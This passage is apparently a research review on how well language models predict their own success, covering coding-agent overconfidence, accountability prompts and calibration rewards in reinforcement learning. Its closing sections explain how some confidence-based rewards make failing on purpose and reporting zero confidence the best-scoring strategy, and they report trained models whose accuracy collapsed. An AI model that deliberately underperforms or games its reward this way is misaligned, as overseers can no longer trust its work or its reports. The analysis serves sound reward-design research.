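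Researchers still dispute what this advantage means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that it appears only after training, and that a model could achieve it by silently working out its answer and then describing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Song and colleagues' objection that models predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concluded instead that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour.

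### Knowledge of oneself, or of what models find hard

A model could predict its success fairly well without introspection, by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks before they tried. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was barely more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared after adjusting for the models' overall ability. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Mathematics looked like an exception because the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were solving each problem in order to say whether they could.

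Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much the same for predictions of behaviour. One of their nine tests concerned ability. Models saw the exact questions and predicted how well they would do, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their results. The correlation was 0.40 when the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.62 when Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's results by averaging the other models' predictions about themselves.

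This limits what accountability could achieve. Having to defend an estimate may make a model judge a task's difficulty more carefully, but it won't tell the model about its own particular weaknesses. (This is an inference, since neither study held the models accountable.)

Models may also have useful information that they leave out of their estimates. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier on surface features of models' written reasoning about their confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no judgements. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their answers in several ways and found that ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. An examiner could therefore learn something from a model's reasoning that the final number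 doesn't show, even if the examination has no effect on the model.

### Estimates before and during coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran two experiments on coding tasks in addition to the one with contracts. In the simpler one, they showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt. The models then attempted the tasks separately from making the predictions. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose among Claude models, but not among Llama or GPT models.

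The prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Failing had no consequences, though, and the models never received their results. Since every model received the same warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning made them more careful.

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used 499 software issues from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Ten models worked on them as agents, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. The models were told that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on whether they resolved the issue. This is outcome accountability for forecast accuracy, but it was only announced, since the models never saw a score.

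The models remained overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Suppose an agent's average estimate rises from 70% to 90% within ten calls on the tasks it solves, but rises from 65% to 88% over the whole task on those it fails. Its estimates distinguish the two groups best early on, even though the agent later knows much more about the code. Barkan and colleagues found that discrimination improved in the early steps for all the Sonnet models, then fell below where it had started.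 Several of these models improved again when asked to reflect on what they had submitted.

One possible explanation is that a long record of work raises an agent's estimate whether or not the work is correct. People seem to adjust their estimates better after finishing a task. In an experiment described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and four models were all overconfident before tasks such as trivia and identifying drawings, but only the people adjusted their expectations afterwards.

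### Nine contracts and a running profit

In the contract experiment, failure had a stated price. To choose the contracts, Barkan and colleagues took 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can be solvable or unsolvable in 2⁹ = 512 different orders. They used every order once and filled each place with a random task of the right kind. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.)

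Half of the contracts at each position were therefore solvable, whatever had come before. A model that accepted every contract, declined every contract, or decided at random would make no profit on average. Declining every contract saved $40 in the earlier example of an agent that succeeds at 30 of 100 tasks, but caution alone earns nothing here, so a profit shows that a model can tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. A perfect predictor would earn $0.50 per contract on average.

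This was easier than it would be in practice because the task set left out every task that some models could solve and others could not. A model could therefore predict its own success just from how hard a task was for models in general. Moran and Whiting found that models' confidence matched their performance mainly on questions where all the models agreed.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT 4.1 responded very differently to their results. Sonnet 3.5 began accepting far fewer offers, about half by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, but its average estimate fell only a little, and it got no better at discriminating between tasks it would complete and tasks it would fail. GPT 4.1 accepted offers at almost the same rate throughout, hardly changed its estimates and made a profit of about zero. Among all the models, profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5. Discrimination improved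 slightly for most models and got worse for several of the smaller ones. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

A model that had accepted everything would by then have seen eight results, typically four successes and four failures. This is only moderate evidence. If the model had expected an 80% success rate, the observed rate would be 30 points lower, while chance alone typically moves the rate over eight contracts by about 18 points, or √(0.5 × 0.5/8). A sensible forecaster might therefore lower its estimates to somewhere above 50%, but it would not leave them almost unchanged, as GPT 4.1 did.

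Models received results only for contracts they accepted, so they got no feedback when they wrongly declined one. The instructions also encouraged caution by telling models to decline anything they weren't confident about and to treat a past failure as a sign that "you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future". After every contract, another message reminded them to reflect on their successes and failures.

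### How profits can rise when estimates hardly change

Barkan and colleagues found that each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. This threshold was usually well above the 50% that would maximise profit for a model with accurate estimates. If many estimates lie just above the threshold, a small drop in all of them can change many decisions.

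For example, suppose a model is offered 100 contracts and can complete 50 of them. It predicts a 95% chance of success on 50 contracts, of which it can complete 35, and an 85% chance on the other 50, of which it can complete 15. It accepts any contract with a predicted chance above 80%, so it takes all 100 and makes no profit. The table shows this model and some ways it could change.

| Change | Estimates for the two halves | Accepts above | Profit | Overconfidence (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
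|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% and 85% | 80% | $0 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Every estimate falls by 10 points | 85% and 75% | 80% | $20 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Only the threshold rises | 95% and 85% | 90% | $20 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Perfect calibration | 70% and 30% | 50% | $20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

In each of the last three rows, the model accepts the same 50 contracts, completes 35 and fails 15. Its profit is $20 whether its forecasts became perfectly calibrated or did not change. AUROC stays at 0.70. The model could already distinguish between the contracts when it accepted all of them, but it did not use this ability. After a 10-point drop, its Brier score is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

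Barkan and colleagues attribute the high thresholds to risk aversion. If a model is indifferent about accepting at 80%, an 80% chance of gaining a dollar offsets a 20% chance of losing one, so the loss must count four times as much as the gain (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). By this measure, every model was risk averse. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates and risk aversion, and they lost money because the estimates were too high.

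But a high threshold could also correct for overconfidence. If a model's forecasts of 80% come true only half the time, 80% is the threshold that maximizes profit. The instruction to decline uncertain contracts could also raise the threshold. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. An earlier abstract of the study, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributes the better performance of the Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 to increased risk aversion. The full paper puts more weight on the drop in overconfidence, and says that a modest drop makes a large difference because the models are risk averse.

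### What the models were accountable for

The models lost money for failed tasks but not for inaccurate forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a financial penalty for inaccuracy would have changed their stated probabilities more.

The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw the same results without gaining or losing money, which existed only as text in the model's context. The change between the first contract and the ninth could therefore have come from the payments, the record of results, the reminders to be careful, or some combination.

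Paying people to finish a task quickly makes their predictions more optimistic, but the contracts did not do the same for most models' predictions. The option to decline a contract may explain the difference. A person who has to do the task gains nothing from a pessimistic forecast, while a model could avoid a loss by expecting to fail and declining. If so, an agent that has to attempt every task might learn less from its losses than Sonnet 3.5 did, though nobody appears to have tested this.

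### Scoring forecasts and showing a track record

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, held models accountable for the accuracy of their confidence within a session. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence in each answer. After each question, it received a score under a proper scoring rule. An answer given with 90% confidence earned 55 points if correct and lost 87 if wrong; at 99%, it earned 60 or lost 187. Fang and colleagues then placed the record of this game, including whether the model had been overconfident, before new questions on other subjects.

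They tested the record with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table shows averages for four models on three sets of questions.

| Added to the prompt | Correct answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 | 0.318 |
| Record of scored forecasts | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 | 0.288 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 | 0.176 |
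| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.166 |

The record alone slightly reduced calibration error in all four models. It improved discrimination (AUROC) for the two models with the worst calibration but worsened it for the other two. Thinking step by step had a much larger average effect, partly because the models got more answers right. This thinking wasn't subject to process accountability, because nobody examined or graded the steps. The game's questions had little to do with the later ones, so the record could indicate that a model was generally too confident but not which subjects it was bad at.

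A record of similar tasks can provide that information. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored each model's past tasks with its stated confidence and the result. After the model finished a new task, their method found 50 similar tasks on which the model had been about equally confident and calculated how often it had succeeded on them. The model also read the record, looked for recurring mistakes and stated its confidence again. The final estimate averaged the calculated success rate and the restated confidence.

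On AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out in everyday apps, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE from 0.164 to 0.087 and raised its AUROC from 0.703 to 0.882. The AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.810 as the record grew from 100 tasks to the full set of several hundred. In the contract experiment, the models' discrimination barely improved, possibly because they had at most eight results to learn from and the tasks were not chosen for their similarity.

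In this method, half of the final estimate comes from a calculation that the model doesn't perform. Another model can also make good use of this kind of record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own past behaviour and asked them to predict the rest, the correlation between the predictions and what the models did was 0.19. Another model with the same information achieved 0.28. But the results in the record have to come from outside the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the model's own judgement of whether it had succeeded, the record became less useful than one with no results. The method provides feedback without penalties, so its success suggests that agents need informative results more than they need consequences, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this by varying the consequences.

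### Whether newer models are less overconfident

The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments date from 2025. Some later models are well calibrated on quiz questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question and had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the comparison, had by far the worst score, 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have scored about 0.19.

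Models are still often overconfident on agentic tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that before starting difficult software tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it completed only 22% of them. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before two sets of command-line tasks.

| Model | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set (points) | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set (points) |
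|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

GLM-5.2, the large model, was the least overconfident. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once, so small models can sometimes predict that they are likely to fail.

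In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a more recent test covering long engineering projects, models read the log of their finished run and forecast their score on hidden tests. Every model's average forecast was too high. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models, overestimated its score the most, by 40 points on average, compared with 13 for Beam 1.0. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

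These figures come from different tasks, and difficulty strongly affects overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more overconfident as questions got harder. On the easiest questions in one set, they were underconfident, answering 92.0% correctly with an average confidence of 80.5%. A new model can therefore look well calibrated on an old benchmark because it solves most of the tasks, but badly calibrated on a harder one.

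Zhang and colleagues' results for SWE-Bench Verified allow a rough comparison of an earlier and a later model on the same tasks. Before any help from past results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.50 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.18. But the success rate also rose, from 31% to 58%. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average estimates were about 81% and 76%, so most of the improvement in ECE came from solving more tasks and only about 5 points came from lower estimates. AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the later model's estimates distinguished its successes from its failures better, at least when made after it had finished the work.

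## Coding agents asked to review their work and look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues compared coding agents' estimates of their own success before starting a task with their estimates after reviewing the finished patch. Only one of the three models clearly improved, even though a finished patch contains more information than a task description. They sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues whose solutions change 107 lines in about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

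New agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One read the issue and the project before the work began, but could not run any code. Others read the record of the run after a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps. A reviewer read the finished patch and the modified project.

None of these agents did the work they were judging, so their estimates show how well a model judges the work of something very like itself. A different model could also do the reviewing. On 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review both their own and each other's patches. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. The paper describes this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. But both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT solved more of the 100 tasks, so the estimates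 may just reflect better work.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Agents reviewing finished patches were far too confident. GPT's average estimate of success was 73% against an actual rate of 35%, Gemini's was 77% against 22%, and Claude's was 61% against 27%. The table also includes reviewers told to look for faults.

| Model | Estimate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
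| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After, hunting for faults | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After, hunting for faults | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
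| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After, hunting for faults | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Using each model's success rate as the forecast for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. Every row of the table is worse than this baseline.

Gemini's ECE and Brier score were better after the work than before it, GPT's were worse, and Claude's hardly changed, but discrimination (AUROC) was slightly better before the work for all three models. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch would need the exact name of a browser-engine option and there was no reference to look it up in. The reviewer saw a patch whose logic looked sensible and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues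 suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

The difference in discrimination could easily be due to chance, though. GPT's AUROC had a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four include 0.5, the score for guessing. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the experiment is too small to show that the earlier estimates discriminate better.

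Estimates fell as the work progressed. Claude's average dropped from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 37% at the halfway point and 17% after three quarters, which was below its success rate. The estimates fell for good and bad work alike. Claude's fell by 46 points on tasks it eventually solved and by 38 on tasks it eventually failed. Lowering estimates across all tasks produced a low ECE without separating good work from bad. At the halfway point, Claude's ECE was 0.19, better than any of its results in the table, while its AUROC was 0.52. GPT's results after three quarters of the steps were similar, with an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.53.

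### An instruction to hunt for faults

The reviewer asked to look for faults had the same patch and project as the ordinary reviewer. Its instructions were to explore the context, look for flaws such as unhandled edge cases, report them, and only then give an estimate.

Asking the reviewer to look for faults is a demand on process, since it prescribes how the reviewer should reach its number. It falls short of process accountability because nobody checked how well the reviewer had searched, and the quality of the search had no consequences. The reviewer can also tell from the instruction what its writer hopes to hear. Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to improve thinking mainly when people don't know their audience's view, and a reviewer told to find problems can comply just by sounding doubtful.

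Telling the agents to look for faults reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points in all three models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Across the models, ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, while reviewers told to look for faults did so for 45%. Even with this instruction, a team that accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would accept nearly half of the failures.

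On one task in the OpenLibrary project, the instruction to look for faults worked as intended. The patch, which failed, added a missing book identifier to a list of fields that the program fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw that the new line matched its neighbours and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The fault-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output and gave it 25%. By contrast, the fault-hunting reviewer still gave 85% to the failed authentication patch that an ordinary reviewer had rated at 92%. It found some concerns but dismissed them as minor.

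Coding agents' habit of stopping once code looks right may come partly from training. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* points out that these agents get immediate, unambiguous feedback when code fails to run, and argues that this teaches them to treat code that runs as a success.

### Lower estimates or better ones

Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the instruction to look for faults lowered agents' estimates on patches that passed and on patches that failed. They did this to separate a general drop in the estimates from any improvement in telling the two kinds of patch apart.

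| Model | Fall on successful patches (points) | Fall on failed patches (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

GPT's estimates simply dropped when it was told to look for faults. For this model, Kaddour and colleagues got much better results by rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates afterwards with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model was told to look for faults.

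The 0.01 may overstate how well rescaling works, because a curve fitted to the same 100 tasks would fit them better than new ones. Rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58, and most of the converted estimates probably lie close to 35%. It also needs a record of results from similar work, whereas a team can ask an agent to look for faults from the first day.

The instruction to look for faults seems to have helped Gemini and Claude distinguish failed patches from successful ones, which rescaling their estimates could not have done. Their estimates fell further on the failed patches, and AUROC rose. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so this evidence is suggestive at best.

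If the signal is real, it may come from the extra work fault-hunting reviewers did rather than from the wording of their instructions. They took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52 per patch, while ordinary reviewers took 12.7 steps and cost $0.23. A fair test would give ordinary reviewers the same amount of work. Some of the gain in calibration can also be achieved without telling the reviewer to look for faults. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT an ECE of 0.32, almost as good as fault-hunting. Taking the higher one gave it the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44.

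Other studies offer limited support for the idea that telling a model to look for errors can bring out judgement it already has. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a small proof of concept on evaluating scientific claims, a model accepted two faulty premises when the prompt was neutral and detected them when explicitly told to audit. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models, concludes that prompting can activate calibration a model already has but can't create it. These findings would fit a reviewer that can find the dropped field in OpenLibrary but doesn't look until asked.

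### Having to explain a rejection

An instruction to justify a verdict is closer to the process accountability of the psychology experiments. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. Sometimes the models only had to answer yes or no, and sometimes they also had to explain a "no" and supply a corrected program. The verdict came first in the response, so the written explanation could not have influenced it. Any effect had to come from telling the model in advance that it would have to explain, much like the early warning in Tetlock and Kim's experiment.

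Most models became stricter when asked to explain and repair faults as well as give a verdict. GPT-4o's rejection rate for the correct programs in one set rose from 26% to 73%. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were. Many had defects, including 79 found after a first audit had removed the obvious cases. A check of programs that reviewers had rejected newly confirmed defects in 39, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of those.

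| Study and scoring | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty programs accepted, verdict only | Faulty programs accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag, after the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

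The last row may overstate how well the reviewers did, because Farrag checked the programs they had rejected most closely. But in all three rows, having to explain made models reject more programs, and most of the additional rejections were of correct programs. In Jin and Chen's results, models rejected faulty programs 47 percentage points more often than correct ones when giving only a verdict, and 31 points more often when they had to explain. In the last row, the gap shrinks only from 95 to 93 points. The newer models already caught nearly every planted fault, which left almost no room for improvement.

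These were yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell from them how calibration changed. A general move towards rejection resembles the fall in GPT's estimates when it looked for faults, and the drop in people's confidence in a judgement after they have to justify it. The explanations were of some use, since when Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time.

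### Announcing a score, a penalty or an audience

A prompt can easily tell a model that it will be held accountable for outcomes. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions about world events, testing one added instruction at a time. (Tetlock and Mellers, who helped run the forecasting tournament, are co-authors.) The table shows some of the 37 instructions. Brier scores here run from 0 to 1.

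| Added to the question | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 13.4 |
| A Brier score will assess the forecast | +0.006 | 14.8 |
| The forecast matters a great deal to the user personally | +0.004 | 14.2 |
| A tip of up to $100, larger for forecasts near 0% or 100% | +0.006 | 16.0 |
| A warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
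| Explain the reasoning, then look for errors in it | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Update a starting probability with each piece of evidence | +0.030 | 19.9 |

Only the last of these instructions differed significantly from no instruction in the main analysis, and it made forecasts worse. The instruction to start from past frequencies, the only one in the table that points to a specific kind of evidence, helped slightly in a simpler analysis.

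Given the size of the experiment, a big benefit from announcing the scoring rule is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about 0.01. That is roughly the size of outcome-accountable individuals' lead over process-accountable ones in the tournament, once both are on the same scale. Schoenegger and colleagues' Brier scores also don't separate calibration from discrimination. The models were older and forecast events they couldn't influence, so the result applies to a coding agent's own patches only by analogy.

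*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to self-prediction by stating a penalty for wrong answers. Ten models could abstain for 0 points or answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing between 0.1 and 100 points if wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 99%. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, and neither did ECE, the Brier score or how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

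Confidence can reasonably stay steady as the penalty rises, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. But the estimates were already poor, and larger penalties didn't improve them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.58 when the penalty was 10 or more. It also didn't follow its stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. It scored −0.54, on a scale where answering everything wrongly scores about −1. When Wang and colleagues made that decision for it by applying the break-even rule to its stated confidence, its score rose to −0.09. The same method raised the scores of all ten models on these questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

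The prompts stated the penalty but left the models to work out the break-even point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating both, which might work better, but in He and colleagues' experiments models followed a stated target only after suitable training. Some models did become more selective under Barkan and colleagues' contracts, and the difference may be that those models had seen their results.

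*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that an audience had just as little effect. Ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and bet on their own victory after each speech. When a model debates a copy of itself, its estimates of its chance of winning should average 50%, but they averaged 64% after the first speech and 75% after the last. When both sides could see the bets, the averages were almost the same (64% and 74%).

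Telling the model to think through why its opponent could win did help. Its confidence then rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67% to 70%, instead of 10 or 11, though it still ended 20 points too high. Like a request to look for faults, this instruction directs the model to evidence against itself, while making its confidence public only lets someone else see it. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't measure discrimination because they had no reliable way to decide who had won.

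### Changes in wording alone

All of these comparisons depend on particular phrases, and confidence can change for reasons unrelated to accountability. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answer fixed and varied only the wording of the confidence question. Equivalent wordings changed the stated confidence enough to reverse decisions based on a threshold. Most of these studies compare one neutral prompt with one accountability prompt, so they can't rule out that a neutral paraphrase would have had a similar effect.

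Severe overconfidence does persist when the confidence question is reworded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal left every model overconfident and changed the gap by less than 10 points for four of the five.

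Choosing a prompt's wording based on its results can improve calibration. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), one model repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt after seeing how the stated confidence compared with the actual results. Calibration and task performance both improved fairly consistently. The gain depended on having results to learn from, which a prompt that only announces a score doesn't provide.

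## Training models with a reward for accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from thousands of scored answers. If the score includes the accuracy of the model's stated confidence, the model is accountable for its forecasts throughout training, even if no prompt mentions accountability.

### Why a success-only reward encourages guessing

Under a success-only reward, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right has an expected reward of 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know", so guessing is always the better choice. The reward also ignores stated confidence. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the model gave it a 99% or a 10% chance of being right, so the model has no incentive to correct an inflated estimate.

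Models trained only on success stay overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares them with models trained on examples of the correct decision (supervised fine-tuning). The success-trained models were about 3% more accurate but remained extremely overconfident, while fine-tuning reduced ECE to about 0.07 on commonsense questions and 0.04 on content moderation. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to the correct decision, in effect scoring that probability with a logarithmic rule, which is proper. Success-only training can also harm discrimination. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) modifies a widely used training algorithm because that algorithm can make models worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

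### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence from its reward for success.

Suppose an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states q. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence, q, equals the true chance of success, p. If p is 0.6, a model that states 60% receives an average reward of 0.36, while one that states 90% receives 0.27.

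A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns an average reward of p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when the model chooses the likeliest answer and reports its confidence honestly, so in theory the penalty for inaccurate confidence does not reduce accuracy.

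### Failing on purpose to match a forecast

The reward must include a term for success. If it were only the negative squared error, a model with a 60% chance of success that honestly stated 60% would average −0.24. It could instead give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0%, and score 0, the best possible score. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 100% would also score 0, but the model can't succeed at will.

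Adding a reward for success doesn't always close this loophole. A logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. With 1 added for success, honest effort at a 60% chance scores −0.07 on average, while failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate that deliberate failure scores higher whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Reducing the weight of the log score shrinks this range but never removes it. Before any reduction in weight, the expected log penalty at a 1% chance of success is 0.056, more than five times the expected success reward of 0.01, and at a 0.01% chance it is ten times the expected reward.

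The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. Failing on purpose with a confidence of 0% gets a reward of 0 in every row, so it is the better strategy wherever the number is negative.

| Reward | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Gain from succeeding after forecasting 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Success minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
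| Success minus twice the squared error | 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Success plus log score | −0.07 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Squared error only | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.60 |

The last column is for an agent that forecasts its success before starting work. Suppose it forecasts a 20% chance of fixing a bug and then finds the solution. If only the squared error counts, the agent receives a reward of −0.64 for submitting a working patch and −0.04 for submitting a broken one, so it gains 0.60 by breaking its patch. Under RLCR, breaking the patch would lower its reward by 0.40.

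*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on the squared error alone, which is reasonable because they forecast world events they can't influence. When a forecast affects the result, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that the forecast with the best expected score can be inaccurate even when an accurate one exists.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a general remedy for cases where the forecaster also chooses the action. The reward should measure how useful the result is and add a forecast score too small to change which action is best. If the best plan has a 60% chance of success and the next best has 50%, the forecast score must count for less than 0.1. RLCR can use a much larger penalty because its expected reward is p², which always rises with the chance of success,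 p.

### Whether training finds the loophole

Tan and colleagues trained small models with each of these rewards. When the reward depended only on confidence, the accuracy of their main model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, fell to almost zero on every dataset they tried it on. The table shows this model's accuracy on factual questions with some of the source texts removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
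|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Success minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
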